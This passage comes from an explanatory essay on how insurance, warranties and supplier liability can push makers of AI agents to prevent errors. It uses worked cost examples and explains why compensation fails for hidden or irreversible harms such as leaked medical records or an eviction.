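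Insurers have started to sell separate cover for AI liability. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy, announced in November, for smaller American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf. Rosanes (2026) explains in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that the policy addresses cases that fall outside standard cyber and general liability policies.

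An insurer could be a very good substitute for the user's own check, because it can employ people who understand the work and it loses money if they are wrong. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in 2025, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard. The Canadian company Armilla, which began offering cover through Lloyd's of London the same year, tests an AI product and then insures against a decline in its performance. That cover protects a buyer if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It would not help the owner if the agent had left a third of its databases open from the beginning, because the agent's performance would not have declined.

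Insurance can also leave the customer to do the checking. Insurers commonly ask applicants what security measures they use, and applicants who answer wrongly can lose their cover. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a company's cyber policy because the company had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof of identity. The shop owner could easily make a similar mistake on a form that asks whether her database restricts access. A policy would be more useful to her if the insurer tested the site instead of relying on her answers.

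She can learn something about a supplier's quality from its warranty even if she never makes a claim. Suppose a supplier promises $6,000 for every faulty site. If 35% of its sites are faulty and customers discover every fault, the promise costs it an average of $2,100 per site. A supplier with only 1% faulty sites would pay an average of $60, so it can afford a promise that the other cannot. But a warranty is a weak signal for hidden defects, because a supplier can safely promise to pay for faults that customers will never find.

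### Preventing errors or paying for them

Liability prevents more errors when the supplier expects to pay for more of the damage. Suppose a security test costs the supplier $20 per site and reduces the share of faulty sites from 35% to 5%, and each faulty site causes $6,000 of damage. The test prevents an average of $1,800 of damage per site. If only one faulty site in ten leads to a successful claim, the test still saves the supplier $180 per site, so the supplier should run it. But if the terms also limit each claim to $240, the test saves only $7.20 per site and the supplier will skip it. Removing the limit here would protect customers even though most would never make a claim.

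Insurance mainly compensates people for losses, and it can make people less careful if the premium is the same whatever they do. It prevents errors when the insurer tests the work before covering it or charges less for safer agents. It also ensures there is money to pay a claim, which liability alone does not, because a small AI company with many faulty sites could go bankrupt.

Compensation works best for losses that are easy to notice and to measure in money, such as a transfer to the wrong supplier or a penalty for a late tax return. It works badly when the user never finds out about the error, such as a tax deduction that the agent failed to mention. Even a user who does find out may have trouble proving what she lost. The tenant would normally have to show that she would have kept her home if the agent had included a better defence. That means arguing the eviction case again, and she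 still can't afford a lawyer to do it.

Compensation can't undo some losses. A hospital can pay patients whose conversations with their doctors leaked, but it can't make strangers forget what they read. The patient who took too much blood thinner may die before receiving any money. A tenant who wins compensation a year after her eviction will still have spent that year living elsewhere, perhaps with her children at a different school.
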